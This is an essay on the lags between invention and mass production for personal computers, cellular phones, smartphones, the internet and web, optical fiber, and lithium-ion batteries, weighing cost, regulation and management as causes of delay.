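Prices suggest that cost was the decisive obstacle to selling personal computers in the 1970s and that management mattered more in the early 1980s. Lampson's figures support the view that the hardware was too expensive for anyone to sell. *Fumbling the Future* is best known for a different explanation, that Xerox's managers had the first personal computer and failed to see its value.

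Lampson's figure of $40,000 seems plausible, even though it excuses a computer he helped to design. It is 2.2 times the $18,000 that Thacker says the first Altos cost to build, while IBM charged nearly $3,000 for a PC whose main components cost about $700, more than four times as much. At $40,000, an Alto for one person would have cost twice as much as a minicomputer that several people could share. Xerox's managers did not ignore the Alto, since they paid for some 1,500 of them, which at $12,000 each comes to about $18 million.

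PARC's laser printer is good evidence for the cost explanation because it came from the same laboratory and company as the Alto. It was also expensive, but a whole office could share one. Xerox turned it into a product, the 9700, which Thacker calls extremely successful.

The cost explanation is weaker for the Star. By 1981 Xerox could probably have sold something like an Alto for around $7,300, but it charged more than twice that for the Star, which had a processor about three times as fast as the Alto's and several times as much memory. Xerox had used the fall in hardware prices to make a better computer instead of a cheaper one, which is what Apple later made. Xerox's managers could have chosen differently, although a cheaper Star might not have sold well in 1981. Apple had very different managers, but its first graphical computer, the Lisa, cost $9,995 in 1983 and was a commercial failure.

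Selling a cheap computer would also have required a different sales organization. IBM concluded that the profit on a PC was too small to pay its own sales force, so it sold the machine through Sears and a chain of computer stores. Xerox, which sold its copiers through sales representatives, would have had to make a similar change by about 1983 to compete with the Macintosh.

Lampson admits that PARC's researchers also overlooked spreadsheets, probably because a research laboratory had little need for them beyond its annual budget. Apple estimated that the spreadsheet program VisiCalc was the reason for 25,000 of its first 130,000 sales. But Campbell-Kelly and colleagues think that word processors or databases would have brought personal computers into offices by the early 1980s anyway, and PARC had an excellent word processor by the mid-1970s.

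## Mobile phones

Handheld mobile phones reached mass production about 18 years after Motorola demonstrated the first one in 1973. For roughly five of those years, engineers had a working network, and the main obstacle was US government restrictions on selling the service. These restrictions probably delayed wide use by less than five years, because ordinary customers also had to wait for cheaper chips.

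### Many small zones

AT&T opened a car-phone service in St. Louis in June 1946. The equipment weighed 80 pounds and filled most of the trunk, according to American Heritage's *The Cell-Phone Revolution* (2025). One powerful transmitter served the whole city, so each conversation occupied a radio channel for dozens of miles around. Most systems became badly overcrowded beyond about 250 subscribers.

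In December 1947 Douglas Ring of Bell Labs proposed covering a city with many small zones, or cells, each with its own low-power transmitter. Neighboring cells use different frequencies so that they don't interfere, but cells further apart can use the same ones. When a caller drives from one cell into the next, the network moves the call to a new transmitter and a new frequency without cutting it off. The number of calls it can carry is

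calls at once = channels × number of cells ÷ cells in the repeating pattern

AT&T's eventual design shared the channels among seven neighboring cells and then repeated the pattern. Frenkiel (2010), one of the Bell Labs engineers behind it, gives an example with 350 channels, or 50 for each cell. A single tower serving 1,000 square miles could carry 350 calls at once. Cells with a radius of one mile cover about 2.6 square miles each, so the same area would need about 385 of them and could carry

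350 × 385 ÷ 7 = 19,250 calls

Small cells also made handheld phones possible. A phone in the old system might need 30 watts to reach a distant receiver, which was practical with a car battery but not with one a person could carry. In a cellular network, less than a watt is enough.

According to Morven's *More information on “Ring’s Ma Bell”*, Ring wrote that the final objective "cannot be realized for a long time to come". The main difficulty was passing calls between cells. The network has to check every few seconds which transmitter best suits each caller. To change cells, the phone must retune while the telephone exchange reroutes the call, and Bell's listening tests showed that people objected to gaps longer than a quarter of a second. Computer-controlled exchanges became widely available in the late 1960s, and microprocessors that could handle the phone's part followed in the early 1970s.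 Frenkiel thinks the radio technology must have seemed almost within reach in the 1940s, but the computing took another quarter of a century.

A simple cellular network was already serving the public in January 1969, on trains between New York and Washington. AT&T divided the 225-mile route into nine zones and put pay phones on board. When a train crossed a zone boundary, it tripped a sensor on the track, and a computer in Philadelphia transferred the calls. Following a train was much easier than following cars around a city because the train's route was known in advance.

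### The wait for permission

AT&T also needed frequencies, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) controls. The FCC passed over mobile phones in 1947, 1949 and 1958, according to *A Brief History of Mobile Communications*, and reserved a large block of spectrum for television instead. These decisions probably caused little delay, since nobody could have built a practical citywide network before the late 1960s. With a firm promise of spectrum, Bell Labs might have put more engineers on the problem, but they would still have had to wait for the computers.

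By 1968 television stations were making poor use of the block, and the FCC opened an inquiry into reassigning part of it. AT&T submitted a detailed plan in December 1971 and expected to offer service within about five years. Broadcasters wanted to keep their frequencies, small mobile-phone companies feared that AT&T would dominate the market, and antitrust lawyers at the Department of Justice had similar worries.

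Motorola, perhaps the most effective opponent of AT&T's planned network, helped to delay it. Motorola sold two-way radios to taxi companies and police departments, and risked losing some of those customers to AT&T's service. On 3 April 1973 Martin Cooper of Motorola demonstrated the first handheld cellular phone, partly to show the FCC that AT&T was not the only company that could build such a system. The phone weighed nearly two pounds, and its battery lasted for only minutes of calls. *Popular Science* reported that New York could have a Motorola network by 1976 if the FCC approved.

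Much of the technical dispute concerned how far apart two cells had to be before they could share frequencies. For a regular grid of hexagonal cells,

reuse distance = cell radius × √(3 × cells in the repeating pattern)

With seven cells in the pattern, the distance between cells that use the same channels is about 4.6 times the cell radius. In Frenkiel's example, this allows about 600 subscribers per square mile. If the distance had to be twice as long, the pattern would need 28 cells and there would be room for only about 100. The right distance depended on measurements of interference and on what listeners considered good sound, so Motorola's engineers could always find something to challenge. Frenkiel recalls that the public debates greatly delayed the project without doing much to settle the issue.

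The FCC at first refused to allow trials in Chicago and Newark, then reversed itself in March 1977, after an appeal that delayed AT&T by a year. The Chicago network began full-time service to paying customers on 20 December 1978. It had 10 cells covering 3,000 square miles, and it remained a "trial" limited to about 2,000 customers for almost five years. During that time the FCC settled on two competing networks in each area and required a single technical standard, so that any phone would work on any network. It issued its final ruling in April 1981. On 13 October 1983 the Chicago trial became the first commercial cellular network in the United States.

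Motorola's first commercial handheld phone, the DynaTAC 8000X, had received FCC approval a few weeks earlier. It cost $3,995, weighed about 28 ounces (800 grams) and provided about half an hour of talk time after about 10 hours of charging. Most early customers bought car phones instead.

### How much of the delay was regulatory

In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, Hausman (1997) blames the FCC for delaying US cellular service by seven to ten years. Other evidence mostly suggests a shorter delay. Tokyo had a cellular network in 1979, and the Nordic countries began opening theirs in 1981.

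| Evidence | When American service could have begun | Delay until October 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Hausman's estimate | 1973 to 1976 | 7 to 10 years |
| AT&T's plan of 1971 | About 1976 | About 7 years |
| Chicago trial, without the year lost to the appeal | Late 1977 | About 6 years |
| Chicago trial as it happened | December 1978 | About 5 years |
| Launch in Tokyo | 1979 | About 4 years |
| Launch in the Nordic countries | 1981 | About 2 years |

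Hausman's upper figure is hard to accept because it implies a launch in 1973, only two years after AT&T presented a plan that it expected to take five. AT&T's own date was a forecast by a company seeking approval, and engineers' forecasts of this kind usually turn out too early. The dates of the foreign launches may be too late, because they show only that a network was possible by then. The Nordic countries, for instance, spent much of the 1970s agreeing on a common system.

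The Chicago trial is the best evidence of how long regulation delayed the first sale to the public. AT&T had production equipment and paying customers there in 1978, but the same network did not go on general sale until 1983, so a reasonable estimate is about five years.

Gregory Rosston, then an economist at the FCC, disputes how much this delay mattered. In a comment published with Hausman's paper, he points out that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. (The first figure is presumably for a car phone.) If prices had also been falling before 1983 at this rate of about 25% a year, a handset would have cost about $11,000 in 1978. The true figure was probably lower, because part of the fall after 1983 came from making phones in larger numbers, and an earlier launch would have started that sooner.

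Some customers would have bought phones even at such prices. In 1980 the United States had about 120,000 mobile phones of the old type and at least 25,000 people on waiting lists, some of whom had waited for 10 years. Cost therefore did not prevent a first sale in the late 1970s, but it was a much more serious obstacle to mass production. Phone makers mostly adopted chips that other industries had developed, so starting five years earlier would not have made them cheap five years earlier.

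Other countries' experience supports this distinction. The United States reached about 30 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 1999. Japan launched cellular service four years before the United States but reached that level only about two years earlier. The Nordic countries launched two years before the United States and reached that level about three years earlier. In *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, Gruber and Verboven (2001) found that, worldwide, countries that were behind caught up slowly, partly because of late licensing and partly because of other lasting differences between countries.

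Hausman's estimate of the cost to consumers is therefore probably too high. He puts the loss for 1983 alone at $33.5 billion in 1994 dollars. He assumes that a network opened in 1973 would have had as many users by 1983 as the real one had in 1994, at prices only 50% higher. Halving the number of users reduces the loss to $16.7 billion. Neither figure accounts for the price of a handset, which was ten times what it would be eight years later.

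Rosston also notes that the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have given the spectrum to a single company. The delay had some benefit, because it gave Americans two competing networks in each area. *A Brief History of Mobile Communications* agrees with AT&T that a single network with all the spectrum would have cost less than half as much per user, but a monopoly might not have passed those savings on to its customers.

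### From business tool to mass product

The number of American subscribers rose from about 92,000 in 1984 to 7.6 million in 1991, according to GAO. Handsets were down to $250 by then, so 1991 is a reasonable date for mass production. Few people had expected such growth, because forecasters had assumed that ordinary people would neither need a mobile phone nor be able to afford one. In 1980 the consultancy McKinsey forecast 900,000 American subscribers by 2000, but the actual number was 109 million. AT&T gave up its cellular licenses when the government broke up the company in 1984, then spent $12.6 billion in 1993 to re-enter the market.

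By the late 1980s mobile networks were running out of capacity. A cell's transmitter, land and equipment could cost as much as a million dollars, which the operator had to recover from its customers. Better signal-processing chips made it possible to serve more of them. Good-quality digital speech had once required 30,000 to 60,000 bits a second, but engineers were reducing this towards 10,000. A channel that had carried one analog call could then carry three digital ones, which eventually cut the cost per user to about a third.

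European countries had nine incompatible analog systems in the 1980s. They agreed on a single digital standard, GSM, which entered service in 1991. Its advantage over the older systems was that customers could use one phone across Europe and manufacturers could sell one design in many countries, which spread the cost of developing chips and handsets over far more units. GSM carried only about as many calls on a given amount of spectrum as the older systems did. American companies spent years arguing over two rival digital methods and ended up using both.

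There is some statistical evidence that common standards helped mobile phones spread. Gruber and Verboven found that a single standard considerably accelerated the spread of analog phones. *Entry, standards and competition*, by Koski and Kretschmer, reports that standardization brought digital service to market sooner and made it spread faster. But it also reports that companies using the same standard competed less aggressively on price than companies with rival standards.

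Payment was another obstacle. The average American subscriber was still spending about $49 a month in 1996, usually under a contract, and companies turned away people with poor credit. Prepaid service, which European operators began selling widely in the mid-1990s, let customers buy credit in advance and use it when they liked. Companies did not risk unpaid bills with prepaid customers, so they could accept teenagers and people without bank accounts. In most of Europe the caller paid for the call, so a prepaid customer could receive calls for almost nothing. Americans usually paid for incoming calls too, which made prepaid phones less attractive in the United States. Growth there came more from new spectrum than from prepaid service, because the spectrum allowed up to six more companies into each area.

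The dates that Gross and colleagues use for the mobile phone are 1970, 1983 and 1999. The last is the year when the United States had 83 million subscriptions, just over 20% of the 377 million it had in 2015. Starting dates other than 1970 give very different lags:

| Event that starts the clock | Year | Years to first sale (1983) | Years to mass production (about 1991) | Years to wide use (1999) |
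|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring proposes cells | 1947 | 36 | 44 | 52 |
| Bell Labs presents the concept | 1970 | 13 | 21 | 29 |
| Motorola demonstrates a handheld phone | 1973 | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| Chicago trial takes paying customers | 1978 | 5 | 13 | 21 |

### The smartphone

The smartphone was also slow to reach mass production, though regulation contributed little to the delay. IBM's Simon, which went on sale in the United States in 1994, combined a cellular phone with a touchscreen, a calendar and e-mail. It cost $899 with a contract, its battery lasted about an hour in use, and customers bought only about 50,000. Apple's iPhone followed 13 years later, in 2007.

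In the meantime, networks limited mobile internet use as much as the phones did. Nokia's Communicator of 1996 had a small keyboard and could send e-mail and reach parts of the internet, but the networks were designed for voice and carried data slowly. By 2007, faster data networks were spreading, lithium-ion batteries lasted longer, and Apple could buy a processor and enough memory to run a full web browser on a pocket-sized device.

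When the iPhone launched, Nokia was already selling tens of millions of smartphones a year, mostly with keypads. The first touchscreen phone went on sale thirteen years before one sold in the millions. As with the Alto, the early product already had many of the right features, but its successors had to wait until the parts were good and cheap enough.

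## The internet, the web and optical fiber

Anyone in the United States could buy an internet connection by about 1991, 22 years after the internet's forerunner linked its first computers. By 1998, 20% of American households had one. The web took only four years to go from a working prototype to 10 million users, because the computers, modems and network it ran on already existed. Optical fiber, which carries long-distance internet traffic, became the backbone of the North American telephone network about 15 years after the first fiber clear enough for telecommunications.

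### An end point for networks

Mass production is an awkward end point for the internet, which grows when owners extend their networks and when other networks join. Factories make the switches, cables and modems, but a company could have made thousands of switches in 1985 without giving ordinary people anything to connect to.

The nearest thing to a production figure is the number of networks attached. Frazer, in *NSFNET*, the final report on the main American backbone (the high-capacity lines that join smaller networks), gives 217 in July 1988 and 50,766 in April 1995. This is a 234-fold increase in 81 months:

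81 ÷ log₂(234) = about 10 months per doubling

The count passed 6,000 in 1992, in line with steady doubling, so no single year stands out as the start of mass production.

Two other events work better. One is the first year in which companies will connect anyone who pays, whatever the customer wants the connection for. The other is the year in which 20% of households are connected. This differs slightly from 20% of the eventual peak, but if the peak is around 90% of households, the two thresholds are only two percentage points apart. Newburger (2001), in *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States*, gives the Census Bureau's figures:

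| Date | Households with a computer | Households with internet access |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | – | 18.0% |
| December 1998 | 42% | 26.2% |
| August 2000 | 51% | 41.5% |

A straight line between the first two internet figures passes 20% in early 1998. The household measure excludes people who went online at work or at a university, as nearly all early users did.

### From circuits to packets

A telephone call in the 1960s occupied a circuit from end to end, even while nobody was speaking. Computers send data in short bursts, so a circuit between two of them is idle most of the time. In 1965 two researchers connected a computer in Massachusetts to one in California over a dial-up line. *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1999) reports that the computers worked well together but that the telephone system was totally inadequate for the job.

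Packet switching cuts a message into small blocks, each labeled with its destination. A switching computer stores a block briefly, chooses a line and passes it on, and the receiving computer reassembles the message. Many conversations can therefore share one line. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, proposed such a network at RAND, an American research institute, because its blocks could find another route if an enemy destroyed part of it. Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory had the same idea independently in 1965, and his laboratory supplied the word "packet". (Leiner and colleagues also credit theoretical work at MIT from 1961 by Leonard Kleinrock, who is one of them.)

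ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for the first packet-switched network, the ARPANET. It asked for bids on the switches in August 1968, and the winning company installed the first one in Los Angeles in September 1969. The network connected four computers by the end of that year. The software took longer. Researchers finished the first general protocol, the rules that computers follow to exchange data, in December 1970, and the sites spent the next two years installing it before users could develop applications. E-mail arrived in 1972 and was the largest application for more than a decade.

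The ARPANET's protocol could not address a computer on any other network. It also relied on the ARPANET to deliver every packet, and if a packet was lost, the program using the protocol would probably stop. This was a serious problem for ARPA's Robert Kahn, who wanted to connect packet networks that used radio and satellites. Kahn and Vint Cerf published a solution in 1974. In their design, which became TCP/IP, the computers at each end check what has arrived and resend whatever is missing. The networks in between only have to forward packets as well as they can, so almost any kind of network can join.

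Within about a year, three teams had versions of TCP that could talk to one another, but the ARPANET did not switch to it until 1983. The reasons for the delay were mostly technical. Experiments with speech showed that a program may work better if it skips a lost packet than if it waits for it, so the designers split the protocol into IP, which addresses and forwards packets, and TCP, which recovers lost packets and which some applications can do without. Programmers also had to write the software for each operating system. ARPA supported a version for Berkeley's Unix, which much of the computer science community used. A group at MIT got TCP running on the Alto and then the IBM PC, after skeptics had said it was too big for a personal computer.

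On 1 January 1983 every computer on the ARPANET had to switch to TCP/IP or lose its normal connection. The switch followed several years of planning and went surprisingly smoothly. ARPA could impose a deadline because it paid for the network. A group of competing companies would have found it much harder to impose one.

### Public money and its conditions

In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American research, began building a larger network for universities, called NSFNET. The NSF made TCP/IP compulsory and spent $200 million on the program from 1986 to 1995. Its acceptable use policy limited the backbone to research and education, which caused trouble when companies wanted to connect. Frazer quotes a manager who asked whether the operator of the network that served Michigan's universities would have to build a second one just for the Ford Motor Company if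 Ford wanted to join.

The policy was much less restrictive than the FCC's restriction on cellular service, because it covered only the subsidized backbone and companies were free to build their own. A few did, and in 1991 they set up an exchange to pass traffic directly to each other, according to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*.

Sources disagree on when the restriction on commercial traffic ended. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* gives 1992. Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, recalls that after a change in 1991, providers stopped asking prospective customers for a research or educational purpose. The last limits ended on 30 April 1995, when NSF closed the backbone and left the traffic to commercial networks. The best date for the start of service open to anyone is 1991, because customers no longer needed to give a purpose for connecting.

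The funding rules probably delayed general commercial service by no more than about three years. Such a service was plausible by September 1988, when 50 companies showed 5,000 engineers that their TCP/IP products worked together. But the backbone had little room for more customers. Its engineers calculated that the 1.5-megabit lines would be full by 1990, and in January 1989 they presented a plan for 45-megabit ones. They had to design new switches while learning to send data over a full 45-megabit line, which nobody had done. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019), from Merit, the university consortium that ran the network, reports that the new lines were not in full production until late 1991.

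Publicly funded work also lost some time to bureaucracy. In 1985 NSF gave ARPA $4 million to connect 40 colleges to the ARPANET. The work took until 1990, when ARPA was already closing the network, and technicians installed and removed some of the equipment in the same week. Still, the subsidy almost certainly made the internet arrive sooner, because it paid for most of the network that companies later wanted to use. Opening the network earlier would not have put many households online, since only 8.2% of them had a computer in 1984.

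### The rival standard

From 1977 an international committee worked on a different set of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). European governments and large computer makers backed OSI, as did General Motors, which had dozens of plants full of incompatible machines. In 1988 even the US government, which had paid for TCP/IP, told its agencies that after August 1990 they must buy computers that used OSI.

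The committee was slow because its computer scientists wanted each packet to travel independently, while its telephone companies wanted a fixed path like a telephone circuit. The committee included both methods in the standard, which made it bigger and more complicated. Equipment makers also had to buy the specifications on paper, one copy at a time, while anyone could read the TCP/IP specifications for free.

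Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, a reply to IEEE Spectrum's history, accepts most of this but gives more weight to the head start of TCP/IP. A network is more useful if more people are on it. Among n computers the number of possible pairs is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

which is 4,950 for 100 computers and 499,500 for 1,000. With ten times as many computers there are about a hundred times as many possible connections, so a newcomer has a strong reason to join the larger network even if the smaller one has better protocols.

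It is hard to say how much delay the contest caused. IEEE Spectrum calls OSI the only option in the 1980s for businesses that wanted to link different kinds of computers. That seems too strong, because Leiner and colleagues record dozens of companies adding TCP/IP to their products in the early 1980s, though many of these companies understood it poorly. Some corporate buyers presumably waited for OSI, but they would have done so in the same years that the funding rules kept them off the backbone. The two delays overlap, so a forecaster should not add them together.

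| Event that starts the clock | Year | Years to service open to anyone (about 1991) | Years to 20% of US households (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baran describes a packet network | 1964 | 27 | 34 |
| ARPANET links its first computers | 1969 | 22 | 29 |
| Cerf and Kahn publish their protocol | 1974 | 17 | 24 |
| ARPANET changes to TCP/IP | 1983 | 8 | 15 |

The 22 years from the ARPANET to open service is close to the 20 that Buxton took from a chart of computing fields.

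### Why the web was so fast

The web is a way of using the internet. Computers called servers hold pages, a program called a browser displays them, and a link on one page can lead to a page on any other server. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the web in March 1989 at CERN, where physicists from many countries needed to share information, and he had a server and browser working by the end of 1990. The public could download the software from August 1991.

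Hardly anyone used the web at first. CERN's *A short history of the Web* explains that the original browser ran only on NeXT computers, which were rare, and that the version for other machines was much less powerful and harder to use. In early 1993 a group at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser with windows and a mouse, and soon adapted it for the PC and the Macintosh. On 30 April CERN gave up its rights to the web's software. The web had about 500 servers in late 1993. A year later it had 10,000 servers and 10 million users. By April 1995 it accounted for more packets on the NSFNET backbone than file transfer did.

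A household that wanted the web in 1994 needed a computer, a telephone line, a modem to send data over the line, and an account with a provider. All were on sale, and millions of homes already had a computer, the expensive part. Between December 1998 and August 2000, the share of households with internet access rose by 15 percentage points, while the share with a computer rose by only 9. At least 6 of the 15 points therefore probably came from homes that connected a computer they already owned. Even in 2001, about 80% of access was by dial-up, according to the Cato Institute's *Digital Divide Update*.

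The modem shows why the same thing could not have happened much earlier. Hecht, in *Birth and Growth of the Fiber-Optic Communications Industry*, gives the speed of the first personal computer modems as 300 bits a second. Suppose a page with one small picture takes up 20,000 bytes:

20,000 × 8 ÷ 300 = 533 seconds

or almost nine minutes. A modem of the mid-1990s, at 14,400 bits a second, needed 11 seconds.

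Technologies that used existing equipment could still fail. Telephone companies and others had already tried home information services that used televisions and telephone lines, but few customers wanted them. Gopher, a system of menus from the University of Minnesota, ran on the same network and computers as the web. In 1993 the university stopped giving away its server software. According to CERN, this prompted Berners-Lee to press the laboratory to make the web free. Gopher lost popularity, but because the Mosaic browser appeared only months before CERN's decision, nobody can separate the effect of a better browser from the effect of making the web free.

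The web took four years to go from the first working browser to 10 million users. That figure excludes the time other people had already spent developing the web's components. Engelbart demonstrated a system with linked documents in 1968, and from then it took 26 years to reach 10 million users.

### Glass clear enough for telephone calls

The web's traffic also needed long-distance capacity, and telephone companies had already laid it for calls. An optical fiber is a thread of glass that guides pulses of laser light. Other researchers doubted that glass could be clear enough, because the best available in 1966 had a loss of 200 decibels per kilometer. Decibels measure loss on a logarithmic scale:

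share of light left = 10^(−loss per kilometer × kilometers ÷ 10)

A fiber that loses 20 decibels per kilometer still carries 1% of the light after a kilometer. At 200 decibels per kilometer, the light falls to 1% after 100 meters, and practically none is left to detect after a kilometer.

Charles Kao and George Hockham, at a British telecommunications laboratory, argued in 1966 that purer glass would carry light with much less loss. Kao (2009) explains in *Sand from Centuries Past* that scattering within pure glass would cause a loss of only about 1 decibel per kilometer, and that most of the remaining loss came from impurities, mainly iron. If glassmakers could reduce iron to one part per million, the loss would fall to about 20 decibels per kilometer.

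To support the argument, Kao's group had to measure the loss in very clear glass using pieces only 20 centimeters long. At 20 decibels per kilometer, a piece that long loses about 0.1% of the light, and effects at its surfaces could easily be ten times as large. The group built its own instruments, and by 1969 it had found a sample of fused quartz with a loss of only 5 decibels per kilometer. Kao thinks this result changed other researchers' minds. In 1970 Corning, an American glass company, made a fiber that beat the 20-decibel target.

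| Year | Material | Loss (decibels per kilometer) | Distance at which 1% of the light is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Best glass available | 200 | 100 meters |
| 1970 | Corning fiber with titanium in the core | 17 | 1.2 kilometers |
| 1972 | Corning fiber with germanium in the core | 4 | 5 kilometers |
| 1976 | Japanese fiber for longer wavelengths | 0.47 | 43 kilometers |
| 2009 | Modern fiber | About 0.2 | 100 kilometers |

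The 1976 figure is from Optica's *Timeline of Innovation Milestones*, and the 2009 figure follows from Kao's remark that losses had fallen to a hundredth of the original target.

Fiber also needed a durable light source. Bell Labs made a semiconductor laser that worked at room temperature in 1970, but its accelerated aging tests did not indicate a life of 100 years until 1977. A British police force already had a fiber link working by September 1975. Lightning had destroyed its radio antenna, and it wanted a replacement that lightning would not damage, according to the IET's *Fibre optics*. Telephone companies began serving ordinary customers over fiber in 1977. Bell's *Atlanta Fiber System Experiment* (1978) records the first commercial traffic on a trial system in Chicago on 1 April 1977, and the telephone company GTE had one running in California three weeks later.

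After that, the telephone industry's caution became the main delay. According to Hecht, its engineers had planned to replace their microwave towers with buried metal pipes that guided very short radio waves, and they would not install fiber without exhaustive trials. In 1980 AT&T was still planning a cable from Boston to Washington with multimode fiber, whose wide core lets light take several paths. Light on the longer paths arrives late and blurs the pulses, so the design needed repeaters every 7 kilometers to renew the signal. Single-mode fiber has a core so narrow that light can take only one path.

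Competition ended the caution. In 1982 MCI, a small rival of AT&T, visited British and Japanese developers, decided that single-mode fiber was ready and chose it for a national network. AT&T and Sprint soon followed, and by 1985 single-mode fiber was the backbone of North America's telephone system.

AT&T had been bolder with undersea cables, where it had little choice. Copper cables had reached their practical limit, and regulators had barred the company from operating satellites. In 1980 Bell Labs announced that its next ocean cables would use single-mode fiber. The first to cross the Atlantic, TAT-8, opened on 14 December 1988 after seven years of work, at a cost of more than $360 million, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. It could carry 40,000 calls, compared with 8,500 for a copper cable laid in 1983. IEEE's *Trans-Atlantic Telephone Fiber-Optic Submarine Cable (TAT-8), 1988* gives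 its length as 5,846 kilometers. At about 50 kilometers per span, the cable needed some 117 spans, compared with 835 at the Boston cable's 7-kilometer spacing.

| Event that stops the clock | Year | Years since Corning's fiber of 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Police force uses a fiber link | 1975 | 5 |
| Fiber carries commercial telephone traffic | 1977 | 7 |
| Single-mode fiber is the North American backbone | 1985 | 15 |
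| TAT-8 crosses the Atlantic | 1988 | 18 |

Fiber is manufactured, so the usual definition of mass production applies to it, and 1985 is a reasonable date for its start. Telephone companies had put many fibers in each cable to cover years of expected ordinary growth in calls. This spare capacity kept the network from becoming congested when web traffic began growing rapidly in 1994.

A new amplifier then multiplied the amount of data each fiber could carry. It strengthens light directly, at many wavelengths at once, and each wavelength can carry a separate stream of data. David Payne demonstrated the first version based on the element erbium in 1987, and by 1995, eight years later, the industry was adopting it rapidly. Elias Snitzer had demonstrated an optical amplifier based on a different element in 1964, but it had to be powered by a flashlamp, and nobody found much use for it.

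## Lithium-ion batteries

Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, six years after a Japanese chemical company had a working prototype and 12 years after an Oxford laboratory found the material for one of the electrodes. The following year Sony made more than a million cells. Electric cars, which use the same kind of battery, did not reach a million sales until 2015, largely because the early cells were far too expensive for a car. The lag therefore depends on whether one counts from the electrode material or the complete cell, and on which customers one considers.

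### What each inventor added

A battery cell has two electrodes separated by an electrolyte, a substance that ions can cross but electrons can't. When a lithium-ion cell powers a phone, lithium atoms in the negative electrode lose electrons, which flow through the phone's circuits. The resulting lithium ions cross the electrolyte to the positive electrode. A charger drives the electrons and ions back. A thin porous film, the separator, stops the electrodes from touching.

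Lithium is the lightest metal and gives up electrons readily, so it can make a light cell with a high voltage. The difficulty was finding electrodes that could take in lithium and release it hundreds of times. Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at the oil company Exxon, used titanium disulfide, whose atoms form layers with room for lithium ions between them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019* (2019) dates the demonstration of a working rechargeable cell to 1976. The cell gave about 2.4 volts, compared with 1.3 for the nickel-cadmium batteries of the time.

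Whittingham's cell had a negative electrode of lithium metal. During charging, lithium settles back on the metal unevenly and can grow needles called dendrites, which may pierce the separator, short-circuit the cell and start a fire. Exxon had a small cell on the market in 1977, according to *History of the lithium-ion battery*, and a Swiss watch company bought it. Adding aluminum to the lithium reduced the dendrites but shortened the cell's life. Exxon's first sale came only a year after Whittingham's cell, but the company had given up on batteries by the early 1980s, so this first sale is weak evidence of how long mass production takes.

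John Goodenough's group at Oxford found a better positive electrode, cobalt oxide, in 1979 and published it in 1980. It gave about 4 volts against lithium metal, and this made it possible to do without the metal:

cell voltage = voltage of positive electrode − voltage of negative electrode

where both voltages are measured against lithium. The carbon that later replaced the metal sits at about 0.5 volts. With titanium disulfide it would have left a cell of only 1.9 volts, but with cobalt oxide it leaves 3.5. Cobalt oxide could also go into the cell with lithium already inside it, so the other electrode did not have to supply any.

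Akira Yoshino at Asahi Kasei, then called Asahi Chemical, developed the anode that the battery still lacked. The electrolytes in use got between the layers of graphite, the obvious carbon to try, and broke it apart. Yoshino's group tried more than 100 carbon materials, according to an essay republished by Bored Reading, and settled on petroleum coke. The disordered regions in the coke seem to have protected the orderly ones that stored the lithium. By 1985 the group had a complete lithium-ion cell. To test its safety, Yoshino built a rig that dropped a weight on cells by remote control. The new cells broke without catching fire, while those with lithium metal reacted more violently.

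### A recall in Japan

The Canadian company Moli Energy began selling a lithium-metal battery in 1988, three years before Sony's product reached the market. According to Jarratt (2020), *New lessons from the epic story of Moli Energy, the Canadian pioneer*, a physicist at the University of British Columbia and a mining company founded Moli in 1977 to commercialize rechargeable lithium batteries. By 1984, Moli had a 2.2-volt cell and was planning factories to make 20 million a year. Its main customer was the Japanese telephone company NTT.

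On 10 August 1989 one of NTT's phones caught fire and gave its user minor burns. Moli first attributed the fire to damage to the cell during manufacture. Months later the investigators concluded that lithium metal was unsuitable for the way people use phones, which discharge slowly over days and then recharge in a few hours. Moli recalled 10,000 phones, ran out of cash and went into receivership early in 1990. Investors had put $120 million into Moli, and a group of Japanese companies bought it for $5 million.

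It is easy to see how such a defect could get through laboratory tests. If a share p of cells will catch fire, the chance of seeing at least one fire among n cells is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

One fire among 10,000 phones gives only a very rough estimate of the fire rate, but if the true rate was 1 in 10,000, a test of 200 cells would have had only a 2% chance of producing a fire. At that rate, a company selling a million cells a year would have had about 100 fires a year. Moli had a factory and a paying customer, but its cells failed too often for mass production.

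*History of the lithium-ion battery* lists four rechargeable lithium-metal batteries, including Exxon's and Moli's, that reached the market and failed. Of the other two, one was discontinued for safety reasons, and the other failed commercially because it had to be charged over several hours to last. Moli survived under its new owners, switched to lithium-ion in the 1990s and still makes batteries.

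### Why Sony was quick

Asahi Kasei had the right chemistry first, but according to The Asia Business Daily's *Asahi Kasei Struggles with Commercialization*, it lacked the machines to coat electrodes and wind them into cells. In June 1986, two of its employees took three cans of slurry to a small battery firm in a converted truck garage in Boston. The firm turned the slurry into 200 cells for $30,000, according to prog.world's *Who invented the lithium-ion battery*. Asahi Kasei's managers still hesitated to enter an unfamiliar business, and the Moli fire made its researchers more cautious.

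In January or October 1987 (the two accounts disagree), an Asahi Kasei research manager took some of the cells to Sony's camcorder division. Sony's own history describes its battery as the result of six competing internal projects and does not mention the visit. But Sony chose a chemistry nearly identical to Asahi Kasei's, so the visit probably made some difference.

Sony wanted the battery for the smaller camcorders it was designing, because nickel-cadmium batteries were heavy. It later advertised lithium-ion batteries as about 30% smaller and 35% lighter than nickel-cadmium ones with the same discharge capacity, according to Pen Based Computing's *Sony Expands Line-Up of Lithium-Ion Batteries for Portable Computing*. Sony's battery engineers also had a customer in the camcorder division, which could design a product around the unfamiliar voltage, whereas Exxon had never found a large customer.

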